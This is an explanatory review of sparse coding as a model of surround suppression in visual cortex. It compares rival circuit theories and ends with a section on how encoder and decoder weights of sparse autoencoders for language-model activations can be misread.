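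Their test with natural patches is better controlled. They gave a linear network the same feedforward weights as the sparse coding network and showed both networks 100,000 patches according to the main text, or 10,000 according to the appendix. For each unit, they selected the patches that evoked at least half of its maximum response. Fewer patches met this threshold for the sparse coding units than for the linear units, and those patches were closer in angle to the unit's dictionary element. Larger dictionaries made the sparse coding units slightly more selective but left the linear units about the same.

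The linear units' lack of a threshold probably accounts for little of the difference. The patches had a typical length of 31.7, and the threshold λ was at most 0.8. If a unit's best patch gave a drive of 15, the linear unit would select patches with a drive of at least 7.5. Subtracting λ from every drive would raise that cutoff only to 7.9. Most of the difference must therefore come from competition.

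Sharper tuning does not necessarily make the model more like V1. Rentzeperis and colleagues found that learned elements already cluster at low circular variance, meaning sharp tuning, while macaque neurons range much more evenly from sharp to broad tuning. Competition that sharpens every unit would increase this mismatch. Goris, Simoncelli and Movshon, in *Origin and Function of Tuning Diversity in Macaque Visual Cortex*, trace the neurons' diversity to differences in both their linear receptive fields and their nonlinear sharpening. A realistic model would therefore need units that differ both in their elements and in how much competition they face.

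Paiton and colleagues also used the contours to predict how adversarial attacks work, which are small image changes designed to alter a network's output. The image change that alters a unit's response most efficiently is perpendicular to the unit's contours. For a linear-nonlinear unit, that direction is always parallel to the filter. For a competing unit, an attack that raises the response moves the image first towards the element and then along it, so the altered image should look more like the element.

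In tests, image classifiers with a sparse coding first layer needed larger changes than ordinary networks in all but one comparison. For handwritten digits, the changes also looked more like the target digit. The geometry explains the direction of the changes better than their size. In the three-element example, the effective filter (1, −0.75) has length 1.25, so raising the response by 0.3 takes a change of 0.24, while the linear-nonlinear unit needs 0.3. Paiton and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not directly address size.

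### Bent contours in recordings

Few recordings test this geometry directly. Paiton and colleagues cite work by Bölinger and Gollisch on salamander ganglion cells, the output neurons of the retina. Cells that preferred uniform contrast across their receptive field tended to have contours that bent away from the origin, and cells without this preference did not. This supports the link between curvature and selectivity, but retinal data are not evidence for sparse coding in V1.

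In macaque V1, Horwitz and Hass applied the method to colour. Their model passes each input through a nonlinearity and sums the results, which Paiton and colleagues note amounts to a two-layer feedforward network. Such a network can produce bent contours without any competition between neighbouring units, so bent contours rule out a single filter followed by a nonlinearity but do not identify the mechanism. A stronger test for sparse coding would measure contours in V1 using spatial patterns, with one axis pointing towards the preferred pattern of another recorded neuron, and check whether the contours bend more when the two neurons' preferred patterns overlap more.

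### Why the element can be right and still predict badly

A unit's dictionary element can be its best stimulus and closely match its dot map without predicting its responses to most images. The best stimulus and the dot map both depend on a small part of image space where competition is weak or largely cancels out, and most natural images are far from that part.

Suppose a patch of length 31.7 gives a unit a drive of 8. The patch and the element are then about 75 degrees apart (the cosine is 8/31.7, or 0.25), and the element accounts for only 6% of the patch's squared length. A linear-nonlinear model ignores the other 94%, but in sparse coding that part determines which competitors become active. Two patches with the same drive can therefore evoke very different responses, and one of them may leave the unit silent.

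An experimenter can measure how much this matters by using the unit's dictionary element as the filter, fitting the best output nonlinearity, and testing the predictions on new natural patches. In a simulation, using the element removes any error in measuring the filter, so the remaining error comes from effects that no function of the unit's feedforward drive can capture.

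## Judging sparse inference against rival explanations

Theories of V1 can disagree about what its responses are for, or about which cells and synapses produce them. Sparse coding is mainly a theory of what the responses are for, so it could be true even if the cortex lacks the wiring of the locally competitive algorithm (LCA). Measurements of synapses can therefore test sparse coding only in combination with a specific proposal for the circuit that implements it.

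### Two circuits for the same coefficients

In the LCA, overlapping units inhibit each other directly. Another circuit reaches the same coefficients without any connections between those units. It has a layer of error units, one per pixel, which subtract the reconstruction from the image:

e = x − Φa

Each coefficient unit raises its activity while φᵢ · e is above λ and lowers it, but never below zero, while φᵢ · e is below λ. The activities stop changing when the optimality conditions from the worked example hold, so both circuits give the same responses to the four bars.

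In the LCA, the long bar silences the short-bar unit because the long-bar unit inhibits it. In the error circuit, the long-bar unit instead inhibits the error units, which then stop exciting the short-bar unit. An experimenter could distinguish the two circuits by recording synaptic currents, but not by recording only firing rates at rest.

### Predictive coding

Predictive coding uses error units to explain nonclassical effects. *Predictive Coding Theories of Cortical Function* (Jiang and Rao, 2021) describes the model that Rao and Ballard proposed in 1999, in which each level of the visual system estimates what caused its input. Each level sends a prediction to the level below, and error units there send back the difference between the prediction and the actual activity. Rao and Ballard suggested that end-stopped neurons in the upper layers of V1 are such error units.

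Higher levels cover more of the image, and contours in natural images tend to continue. A higher level trained on natural images therefore predicts a long bar better than a short one, so the error units respond less to the long bar. When Rao and Ballard removed the feedback, their error units kept responding to long bars.

For example, suppose V1 has one estimate for a left patch and one for a right patch, and a higher unit predicts that each will equal their average. If a bar appears only in the left patch, the estimates are 1 and 0, the prediction is 0.5, and the left error is 0.5. If the bar covers both patches, the estimates are both 1, the prediction is 1, and there is no error.

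In this example, the left error is always half the difference between the two estimates. If the estimates are linear in the image, the error unit is therefore a fixed linear filter with an inhibitory end zone. A dark bar in the right patch alone would excite it, so that patch lies inside its classical receptive field. Lian and Burkitt note that Rao and Ballard's end-stopping simulations used linear predictions and that their model penalised the square of the activity. These choices make the cost quadratic, so at its minimum every estimate and error is a linear function of the image. The simulations reproduce the length tuning curve, but that version of the model cannot produce end-stopping that is nonclassical in the sense used here. A sparse penalty or a nonlinear prediction removes this limitation.

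Predictive coding accounts for more than end-stopping. Jiang and Rao credit Spratling's 2008 and 2010 models with explaining cross-orientation suppression and facilitation by surrounds of a different orientation. Sparse coding produces nearly the same effects, so reproducing more effects is unlikely to help researchers choose between the two theories.

In fact, the two theories can be mathematically identical. Jiang and Rao treat sparse coding as predictive coding with a single level and a preference for estimates that are mostly zero. Lian and Burkitt give the conditions for a network with one error layer and one response layer. Predictive coding minimises

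½‖x − f(Φa)‖² + (penalty on activity) + (penalty on weights)

where f is the function that turns the summed elements into a prediction. If f is linear and the network fixes the length of each element instead of penalising the weights, the equations for inference and learning are the same as in sparse coding. No recording of the coefficients could then separate the theories.

Two differences fall outside these conditions, and experiments can test both. Hierarchical predictive coding requires a higher area to shape V1's responses, and Rao and Ballard's account of end-stopping requires the recorded neurons to signal errors rather than coefficients.

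### Divisive normalization

In divisive normalization, a neuron's response is its own drive divided by the pooled drive of many neurons. Heeger introduced it to account for nonlinear responses in cat V1. A common form, which Lian and Burkitt use, is

sᵢ = γ dᵢⁿ / (ρⁿ + Σ dₖⁿ)

Here dᵢ is the neuron's feedforward drive, and the sum covers the whole pool, including the neuron itself. The parameter γ sets the highest possible response, ρ sets how strong the drive must be to approach it, and n sets the steepness. This one formula produces contrast saturation, which basic sparse coding lacks, and suppression by masks and surrounds.

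It also produces end-stopping in the four-pixel example. The table shows the short-bar unit's response under both theories, with γ = 1, ρ = 0.5 and n = 2 for normalization. In the last two columns, an element covering only the right half of the image replaces the long-bar element, so the two elements no longer overlap.

| Bar length | Sparse coding, overlapping | Normalization, overlapping | Sparse coding, no overlap | Normalization, no overlap |
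|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 0.62 | 1.31 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.32 | 1.31 | 0.47 |

Normalization suppresses the short-bar unit whether or not the other element overlaps it, because any drive in the pool enlarges the denominator. Sparse coding suppresses the unit only when the two overlap. This difference matters most for distant stimuli, and Capparelli and colleagues point out that most of the stimuli behind the observed surround effects extend far beyond the recorded neuron's input field. A normalization pool can be made wide enough to fit the data, but this flexibility makes the formula less informative.

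A statistical theory gives a purpose for the division, which the formula alone does not. *A probabilistic model of visual segmentation explains early visual cortical dynamics* (Biswas and Coen-Cagli, 2026) describes a model in which each local feature value is the product of two hidden quantities, one specific to the feature and one, such as contrast, shared across a region. A neuron that represents the feature must remove the shared quantity, which its neighbours help to estimate. Schwartz and Simoncelli linked gain control to the statistics of natural signals in 2001, and Coen-Cagli and colleagues have developed this approach for V1. The approach aims to separate local features from shared contrast rather than to use few active neurons. It predicts suppression between features whose strengths vary together, even if they don't overlap.

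Lian and Burkitt connect normalization to sparse coding through the activity-dependent charge h that they use in place of λ. The two theories match exactly only for a network with one neuron, where the charge is

h(a) = ρ(γ/a − 1)^(−1/n) − a

With several neurons, they show that normalization gives a curve of the same shape when a stimulus changes only in strength. The curve's ceiling and the strength at which the response reaches half of it depend on the stimulus pattern and the other neurons' weights, so they find no simple formula for an equivalent h.

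No choice of h can make sparse coding match normalization in general, and two perpendicular elements are enough to show this. Because the elements don't overlap, each unit satisfies dᵢ − aᵢ = h(aᵢ), so its response depends only on its own drive, whereas a normalized response also depends on the other unit's drive. Normalization and sparse coding are therefore different theories of how neurons interact, even though they can match for a single neuron.

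An experiment with plaids tests the form of normalization in which all neurons share one denominator. If they do, adding a surround must reduce all their responses by the same factor. Obeid and Miller describe the experiment, by Trott and Born, in *Stabilized Supralinear Network Model of Responses to Surround Stimuli*. Trott and Born expressed the population's response to a plaid as a weighted sum of its responses to the two component gratings, then added a surround that matched one of them. The surround reduced the matching grating's weight more than the other's. This counts against a single shared denominator, but not against versions of normalization in which the surround acts separately on each neuron's inputs. Sparse coding should produce the same pattern, because a matching surround mainly activates elements that extend the matching grating, but confirming this would require a simulation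 with a learned dictionary.

### The stabilized supralinear network

The stabilized supralinear network is a circuit theory in which the firing rates of excitatory and inhibitory cells rise as a power of their input. Because the rates rise more steeply as input grows, the same synapse has a larger effect when the cell is already active.

Suppose a cell's rate is 0.01 times the square of its input, and local excitation returns one unit of input for every unit of firing. At an input of 10, one extra unit of input adds about 0.2 to the rate, so activity fed back through the loop dies away. At an input of 60, it adds about 1.2, and without inhibition the excitatory cells would drive each other to fire faster and faster. The network's activity therefore depends mostly on external input when the stimulus is weak, and mostly on recurrent connections when it is strong.

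Obeid and Miller simulated 5,625 excitatory and 5,625 inhibitory cells on a map of V1's upper layers. A large, high-contrast stimulus suppressed both types, with mean suppression indices of 0.79 for excitatory cells and 0.27 for inhibitory cells. Suppression in this network begins when the surround shifts the local balance towards inhibition. The excitatory cells then fire less, so their neighbours, including the inhibitory cells, receive less excitation. A suppressed cell therefore ends up with less inhibition as well as less excitation.

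The network also partly reproduces the macaque result that the most suppressive surround tends to match the centre's orientation, not the cell's preferred one. In the simulation, the most suppressive orientation shifts by about half a degree for each degree of change in the centre's orientation, compared with nearly one degree in recordings. Obeid and Miller explain that a cell shown a non-preferred orientation receives most of its local input from neighbours that prefer the orientation shown, so a surround that suppresses them removes most of the cell's input.

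These successes depend on wiring that the modellers chose. To make inhibition fall, they needed very strong local connections, and they needed excitatory connections to reach relatively farther onto inhibitory cells than onto excitatory cells. Physiologists have not measured how the strengths of these two kinds of excitatory connection change with distance, so Obeid and Miller treat the second requirement as a prediction. They also report that the surround increased inhibition in an earlier two-dimensional version of the network, so supralinear units alone do not guarantee that inhibition will fall.

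### Which contrasts are real

| Theory | What lowers the response | What the responses are for |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding | Overlapping units that explain the same part of the image | Describing the image with few active units |
| Hierarchical predictive coding | Better predictions from a higher level | Correcting estimates at several levels |
| Normalization | Activity in a pool of neurons | In its statistical form, separating features from shared contrast |
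| Supralinear network | Loss of recurrent excitation in a circuit that inhibition stabilises | Left open |

Sparse coding and the supralinear network answer different questions. Obeid and Miller cite work showing that surround suppression can arise from inference about hidden causes, and that supralinear circuits can carry out such inference. A supralinear circuit could in principle perform sparse inference, though someone would have to find connections that make it do so.

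The explanations conflict directly only on narrower questions. Sparse coding and normalization differ on whether a competitor must overlap the neuron it suppresses. The LCA and the supralinear network differ on which currents change. Basic sparse coding and hierarchical models differ on whether suppression in V1 needs other areas.

### Measuring excitatory and inhibitory currents

A surround can suppress a cell by inhibiting it directly, which raises the cell's inhibitory conductance, or by inhibiting the cells that excite it, which mainly reduces the excitation it receives. *Recurrent circuits encode de novo visual center-surround computations* uses this distinction to study surround suppression in the mouse superior colliculus, a visual area in the midbrain. The same distinction applies in V1.

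Obeid and Miller cite V1 recordings (Ozeki et al., 2009; Adesnik, 2017) in which the surround reduced both excitatory and inhibitory input. This is a problem for the LCA because, in the end-stopped unit that Zhu and Rozell examined, inhibition kept growing while the feedforward drive levelled off.

Other recordings give conflicting evidence about inhibition. Sachdev and colleagues describe a study in which Haider and colleagues showed naturalistic movies to anaesthetised cats. Inhibitory potentials in excitatory cells were about 40% larger when the movie covered the surround as well as the classical receptive field. *Non-linearity of spatial integration varies across layers of primary visual cortex* finds no strong role for inhibition. Stimulating the suppressive region alone depolarised cells and increased the fluctuations of their membrane potential, whereas strong inhibition would have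 damped those fluctuations. If the LCA's internal state stands for membrane potential, the model again predicts the opposite of this depolarisation. In the four-pixel example, lighting only the third pixel pushes the short-bar unit's state to 0.28 below rest.

Stimulus size could explain part of the disagreement over inhibition. In Obeid and Miller's network, excitatory cells respond most to stimuli 1.14 degrees wide on average, and inhibitory cells to stimuli 1.75 degrees wide. Between these sizes, enlarging the stimulus makes inhibitory cells fire more and excitatory cells fire less. A moderate surround could therefore increase inhibition and a larger one reduce it in the same circuit. Recording excitatory and inhibitory currents in each cell at many stimulus sizes would test this.

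Sparse coding might also avoid the problem with a different circuit, but adding inhibitory cells is not enough. Zhu and Rozell (2012), in *Biologically realistic excitatory and inhibitory cell properties*, report nonclassical effects in a sparse coding network with separate excitatory and inhibitory cells. But if the inhibitory cells only relay the competition, the total inhibition reaching a unit is unchanged and still grows with the bar.

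However, the coefficient depends only on the difference between excitation and inhibition, so a circuit can add the same amount to both. Suppose similarly tuned neighbours send a unit excitation equal to k times its response a, and inhibitory cells cancel this exactly. If C is the competition from other units, the total inhibition is

C + ka

When a larger stimulus raises C by some amount without changing the feedforward drive, an active unit's response falls by the same amount. The total inhibition then changes by (1 − k) times that amount, so it falls whenever k exceeds 1.

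For the short-bar unit in the four-pixel example, with k = 2, the currents are:

| Bar length | Response | Inhibition in the LCA | Excitation with k = 2 | Inhibition with k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.31 | 0 | 4.04 | 2.63 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 2.71 | 1.96 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.34 | 1.41 | 1.34 |

The responses are exactly those of the LCA, but the excitatory and inhibitory currents both fall as the bar lengthens. Because k > 1, excitation would grow unchecked without inhibition, the same kind of instability that the supralinear network relies on. Falling inhibition therefore shows that the circuit is not literally wired like the LCA, but it could still perform sparse inference.

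The added currents cancel and do nothing for the sparse coding objective, so the theory allows inhibition to fall but does not predict that it will. Real inhibitory cells also respond with a delay, so a simulation would need to show that the circuit stays stable. The error circuit resolves the problem less completely. It moves the growing inhibition onto the error units, but a leaky neuron would still need recurrent excitation to sustain its response.

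A further test is to stimulate inhibitory cells. If a circuit depends on them for stability, exciting them can paradoxically lower their activity, because they lose more excitation from the cells they suppress than the experimenter adds. Wu, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Characteristics and dynamical signatures of recurrent cortical circuits during context-dependent processing*, fitted supralinear networks to mouse V1 and analysed the ten best fits, all of which needed inhibition for stability even without a visual stimulus.

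Their analysis also shows how the test can mislead. Inhibitory cells that express the protein parvalbumin supplied most of the inhibition to excitatory cells for small stimuli, while those that express somatostatin dominated at the centre of large ones. Stimulating all somatostatin cells equally did not always lower their average activity, even in networks that needed them for stability. The paradoxical decrease appeared only along a spatial pattern with stronger stimulation at the centre. If that pattern makes up 40% of a uniform stimulus and has a response of −0.5, while the other 60% has a response of +1, the average still rises by 0.4. An experimenter who stimulates uniformly and sees an increase therefore can't conclude that the circuit is stable without those cells.

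### Silencing feedback

Basic sparse coding has no higher area, so silencing higher areas should leave suppression intact. In Rao and Ballard's model, it should remove much of the error units' suppression. Recordings show a result between these predictions: silencing higher areas weakens suppression but does not eliminate it.

Klavinskis-Whiting, King and Harper (2026) show in *Hierarchical recurrent temporal prediction* that such a result need not involve error units. They trained a network with three groups of units on movies of natural scenes. The first group, which stands for V1, predicts the next frame, and each higher group predicts the future activity of the group below. The groups exchange ordinary activity instead of explicit errors.

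After training, the researchers removed the feedback and repeated the grating-size test. The first group's median suppression index fell from 51.6 to 19.8 on a scale of 100. Feedback had reduced the group's average response to the largest grating by 24.8%, compared with 33.6% in mouse V1 and 52% in macaque V1. A feedback-silencing experiment can therefore show that suppression partly comes from higher areas, but not that those areas send predictions for V1 to subtract.

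Small stimuli are more informative. In the two-patch example, a bar in the left patch gives an error of 0.5 with feedback and 1 without it, so silencing feedback should increase an error unit's response even to a short bar. In marmoset V1, silencing feedback instead reduced responses to stimuli inside the classical receptive field, and Klavinskis-Whiting and colleagues found the same in their network. This counts against treating the recorded neurons simply as subtractive error units. However, when stimuli also covered the nearby surround, removing feedback reduced the network's responses but slightly increased those in marmosets.

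Klavinskis-Whiting and colleagues also compared networks with different training goals and connections:

| | Mean suppression index (0 to 100) |
|---|---|
| Mouse V1 | 37.2 |
| Temporal prediction with recurrent connections and feedback | 55.1 |
| Temporal prediction with feedforward connections only | 7.3 |
| Autoencoder with recurrent connections and feedback | 84.8 |

The feedforward network has the same objective as the full model but produces almost no suppression. The autoencoder has connections similar to the full model's but a different objective, and it produces too much suppression. Both the objective and the connections therefore matter in these networks. The comparison does not test sparse coding, because the autoencoder does not search for the sparsest description of each image.

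### Timing

Competition in the LCA takes time to develop. In the four-pixel example, with a time constant of 12 milliseconds, the short-bar unit's response to the long bar peaks at 0.53 after about 14 milliseconds and then declines to zero. At that peak, the response is only 32% lower than the unit's response to the two-pixel bar at the same moment, but after 30 milliseconds it is 60% lower. If V1 works this way, suppression should deepen after the response begins, and the earliest spikes should follow the feedforward drive most closely.

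Such a delay would be evidence for a recurrent process, but predictive coding and supralinear networks can also produce delays. The decay of activity is not decisive either. When experimenters silence the thalamic input to mouse V1, activity decays with a time constant of about 10 milliseconds. The excitatory cells in Obeid and Miller's model do the same despite their strong recurrent excitation. The LCA also decays quickly enough to fit this result, since both units in the three-pixel example fall silent within about 25 milliseconds of losing their input.

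Biswas and Coen-Cagli offer a more distinctive timing test. Their model alternates between estimating image features and grouping them into segments (regions that belong to the same object or surface). The current grouping changes the feature estimates, which represent V1 responses. In simulations with 12 natural images, average responses rose quickly and then declined, and the ratio of response variance to mean also fell, as it does in V1. The initial rise calls for some caution because it depended strongly on the random starting segments and the researchers excluded the first four iterations.

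The model also predicts stronger responses where the grouping is uncertain, often near the borders of objects. This effect remained when Biswas and Coen-Cagli compared regions of equal contrast, although the overall correlation between uncertainty and firing was only 0.18. For a few images, different random starts led to different groupings and different time courses of variability.

One proposed test uses cues to change how an animal groups a fixed image. Basic sparse coding predicts no change in the final coefficients, because they depend only on the image, the dictionary and λ. If V1 responses changed with the grouping, basic sparse coding would need feedback about segments to explain this. The experiment would have to control attention, which can also change responses to a fixed image.

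### Stimulating single neurons

Stimulating one neuron tests competition more directly than adding light to the image, which drives many neurons at once. In the three-pixel example, giving the short-bar unit an extra drive of 0.1 raises its response by 0.20 and lowers the long-bar unit's response by 0.14. More generally, a unit should suppress active units that overlap it positively and have less effect on those that don't, although indirect connections can change the result.

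In 2019, Chettih and Harvey used light to make individual neurons in mouse V1 fire while the animals viewed visual stimuli. The stimulated neurons suppressed their neighbours on average, and similarly tuned neurons more than dissimilar ones. This fits sparse coding's competition between overlapping elements well and is harder to explain with a pool that suppresses every neuron equally. The result is not conclusive, because a supralinear network or a normalization pool with suitably tuned connections could produce the same average pattern.

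Newer versions of sparse coding complicate the prediction. Yun, Belsten and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a mechanistic understanding of inference in visual cortex and diffusion models*, added a learned matrix M to the cost, which describes how pairs of elements tend to occur together in natural images. During inference, the interaction between units is

ΦᵀΦ + cM

where c sets the influence of the learned pairs. The first term produces the familiar competition through overlap. After training on natural images, M linked separate elements that lie along the same line with excitatory connections. If two active units have no overlap, for example, and an interaction of −0.3, an extra drive of 0.1 to one raises its own response by 0.11 and the other's by 0.03.

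Neurons with similar preferred orientations should suppress each other if their receptive fields overlap, but may facilitate each other if their receptive fields are farther apart along a contour. To predict the effect of stimulation, an experimenter would therefore need to map the position and shape of each receptive field as well as its preferred orientation.

The effect should also depend on the image. In the model by Yun and colleagues, as in basic sparse coding, a small extra drive to a silent unit has no effect, and activity spreads only among units that are already active. With the two-pixel bar, for example, an extra drive of 0.02 to the long-bar unit changes nothing, while with the three-pixel bar the same drive lowers the short-bar unit's response by about 0.03. The best test would stimulate the same pair of neurons during several images, some that activate both neurons and some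 that activate only one. The stimulation would have to be weak enough to change a neuron's input without forcing it to fire, because a forced spike can affect other neurons even if the image leaves the stimulated neuron silent.

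## Reading encoder and decoder weights in sparse autoencoders

Physiologists have to infer a V1 neuron's connections from its responses. Researchers who study artificial neural networks can inspect every weight, but weights are easy to misread when units overlap. The problem is visible in sparse autoencoders because competition between units affects each unit's encoder and decoder weights differently.

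### From sparse coding to sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents a token as an activation vector, a list of often a few thousand numbers. According to the superposition hypothesis, the model stores more features than the vector has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and using only a few at a time. If so, finding the features in an activation vector is the same kind of problem as finding which dictionary elements make up an image.

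To find the features, researchers collect activation vectors from one layer and train a sparse autoencoder on them. For an input x, the activity of unit i and the reconstruction x̂ are

aᵢ = f(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = Σ φᵢaᵢ + c

The encoder weights wᵢ compute the unit's activity, and the decoder weights φᵢ are its dictionary element. Training sets both, along with the constants bᵢ and c. In the basic version, f is a rectifier (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero, and training minimises reconstruction error plus a penalty on total activity. A TopK autoencoder has no such penalty and instead keeps the K largest values of wᵢ · x + bᵢ and sets the rest to zero.

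Sparse coding searches for the best coefficients for each input separately, while the encoder computes coefficients in one pass, which statisticians call amortised inference. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) defines a sparse autoencoder as an amortised solution to the sparse inference problem. The amortisation gap is how much worse the encoder's coefficients are than the best ones for the same dictionary.

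A ReLU autoencoder therefore combines the two models of V1 compared so far. Its decoder is a sparse coding dictionary, but each unit's response comes from a linear-nonlinear model.

### Why the two sets of weights should differ

Suppose that x is an exact sum of dictionary elements, with no constant. The encoder's weighted sum for unit i is then

wᵢ · x = (wᵢ · φᵢ) aᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · φⱼ) aⱼ

where the second sum runs over the other units. The first term is proportional to the coefficient we want, and the rest is interference. If the encoder weights equal the decoder weights, an arrangement called tied weights, each active competitor interferes in proportion to its overlap. In Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, this calculation shows why a feature that is absent can still have a large inner product with the input.

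A better encoder would have wᵢ · φᵢ = 1 and wᵢ · φⱼ = 0 for every competitor. This is impossible in an overcomplete dictionary if φᵢ is a combination of the other elements, because weights perpendicular to all the other elements would also be perpendicular to φᵢ. A single filter can at best cancel the competitors that are active most often.

In the four-pixel example, the short-bar unit has decoder weights (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0), and the long-bar unit has decoder weights (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). If the encoder weights are the effective filters that the units have when both are active, (0.71, 0.71, −0.71, −0.71) and (0, 0, 1, 1), a bias of −0.1 each is enough to nearly reproduce the inferred responses:

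| Bar length | Short-bar unit, inference | Short-bar unit, encoder | Long-bar unit, inference | Long-bar unit, encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.90 | 1.90 |

The short-bar unit adds nothing to the right half of the image. Its encoder has negative weights there to cancel the long-bar unit, which makes it look like a detector for a bright left half next to a dark right half. The long-bar unit's encoder is also misleading, because it gives zero weight to two of the pixels that the unit brightens. Negative encoder weights can therefore indicate a unit's competitors, much as an inhibitory end zone does in a neuron's effective filter. This parallel is an inference from the shared equations, not a finding about language models.

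### How much encoders and decoders differ in practice

The cosine similarity between encoder and decoder (their inner product after scaling both to length 1) is 0.71 for both units in the example. For a unit with one competitor of overlap g, the encoder that exactly cancels the competitor has a cosine similarity of √(1 − g²) with the decoder.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) reports high alignment between encoder and decoder weights in autoencoders for Gemma 2, a family of language models. Units can still compete when alignment is high. With a single competitor, for example, a cosine of 0.9 would correspond to an overlap of 0.44. Real units have many competitors, so this conversion only gives a sense of scale.

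A low cosine can also arise simply because training constrains the encoder only on the inputs it sees. In the four-pixel example, the encoder (0.71, 0.71, −0.67, −5) fits the short-bar unit's four responses better than the one in the table, but its cosine with the decoder is only 0.19. Any fourth weight negative enough to silence the unit on the longest bar gives the same responses, so a large encoder weight is not necessarily important.

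Liu and Deng also compared encoder weights with the vectors that represent input tokens, and decoder weights with those that determine output tokens. In another language model, Llama-3.1-8B, many early-layer units had encoders that matched a coherent group of input tokens, but few had decoders that matched a group of output tokens. The pattern reversed in late layers, and in the final layer over half of the decoders matched a group. However, Llama uses different vectors for input and output tokens, so the two comparisons could disagree even if every unit had identical encoder and decoder weights. Comparing the two sets of weights directly is a better test of whether they differ.

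Which units match across autoencoders can also depend on whether one compares encoder or decoder weights. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) matched units from a published Gemma autoencoder to units in one trained on a specialised domain, once by decoder and once by encoder. Units with closely matching decoders mostly had closely matching encoders too, but a smaller group had different matches under the two methods.

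### Where one filter fails

The plaid example has elements for the test, the mask and their equal mixture, (1, 1)/√2. For the mixture unit, encoder weights of (1.33, 1.33) with a bias of −1.35 fit three of the inputs well but fail when the test grating becomes stronger:

| Test | Mask | Mixture unit, inference | Mixture unit, encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
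| 1 | 1 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 1.98 |

The encoder depends only on the total strength of the two gratings, so it cannot distinguish a strong test grating from an equal mixture of the two. If the test unit correctly responds at 1.90 and the mixture unit wrongly responds at 1.31, the reconstruction of (2, 0) is (2.83, 0.93), and the sparse coding loss rises from 0.20 to 1.09.

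No other choice of weights (w₁, w₂) would solve this, whatever function follows the filter. The function must give the same response to any two inputs with the same weighted sum. The input (1, 1) should evoke a response of 1.31, but some input that should evoke no response always has the same sum, w₁ + w₂. If that sum is zero, a blank input shares it. If it is not zero, at least one weight has the same sign as the sum. If that weight is w₁, a test grating of strength (w₁ + w₂)/w₁ with no mask has the same sum, but inference gives 0 for a test grating alone at any strength. If it is w₂, the same argument applies to the mask alone.

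Two theorems support this point more generally. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that a linear-nonlinear encoder must have an amortisation gap when inputs have more possible features than dimensions and at least two features are active at once, even if the features are sparse enough for exact recovery. Vafaii and colleagues, including Olshausen, later studied features that are either on or off, with Gaussian noise added to the input. They proved that if a feature's element is neither perpendicular nor parallel to some other element, no single filter followed by a function of its output gives the exact probability that the feature is on. They attribute this to explaining away, which links the result explicitly to sparse coding in vision.

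The second theorem does not cover TopK autoencoders, because whether a unit fires in them depends on the other units. But TopK only ranks units and does not subtract their overlap. With tied weights and K = 2, the input (2, 0) produces an activation of 2 in the test unit and 1.41 in the mixture unit. TopK keeps both and reconstructs (3, 1), although the test unit alone would have reconstructed the input exactly.

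### The cost of one-pass inference

In early experiments, O'Neill and colleagues generated artificial inputs with 8 dimensions from 16 features, with 3 active at a time. When each method had to learn its own dictionary, sparse coding's coefficients matched the true ones over 10% better than a sparse autoencoder's did. They also trained an autoencoder and an LCA network, each with 16,896 elements, on activations from GPT-2 Small, and had GPT-4o write and test a description of each of 500 randomly chosen features per method. The median score was about 0.6 for both methods. An encoder with one hidden layer scored 0.83, which suggests that a more flexible encoder can help without a search for each input. The LCA network was not well optimised, so its score is weak evidence against iterative inference.

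*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) separates errors caused by inference from errors caused by the dictionary. The study trained autoencoders on artificial data that left out certain combinations of features, then tested them on those combinations. This is hard for an encoder, which may have learned to cancel only the competing features that usually appear together. When an iterative solver used the true dictionary, labels could be predicted from the recovered features with about 97% accuracy, even for the new combinations. But running the same solver on the autoencoder's learned dictionary did not meaningfully improve recovery, because many of the dictionary's elements pointed in the wrong directions.

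Iterative inference does not guarantee a good dictionary either. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues used it during learning, it worked well with up to 500 features, but with 5,000 features the learned elements had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones. On eight text-classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, the iteratively learned dictionary had a small but consistent advantage over a TopK autoencoder, with a mean accuracy of 95.8% compared with 94.6%. The raw activations gave 95.6%.

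Better inference more reliably improves reconstruction. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, Mendoza-Smith (2026) froze trained dictionaries and replaced their encoders with orthogonal matching pursuit, which adds one dictionary element at a time and refits all the coefficients each time. The scores below measure how well the language model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces its activations. A score of 1 means it predicts as well as with the original activations, and 0 means it predicts as badly as when they are replaced with zeros.

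| Autoencoder | Qwen2.5-3B, encoder | Qwen2.5-3B, pursuit | Llama-3.2-1B, encoder | Llama-3.2-1B, pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied, 7 weights per element | 0.828 | 0.901 | 0.608 | 0.726 |
| Tied, 102 weights per element | 0.919 | 0.933 | 0.758 | 0.798 |
| Untied, 816 elements | 0.945 | 0.952 | 0.873 | 0.880 |

The gains are largest for tied encoders, which have no separate weights for cancelling competitors. This fits the argument above, but dictionary size may also contribute. The tied dictionaries have 16,384 elements for 2,048 dimensions, while the untied one has fewer elements than dimensions and so could avoid most overlap. The pursuit algorithm is much slower than the encoder, processing 13,000 tokens per second compared with 1.8 million.

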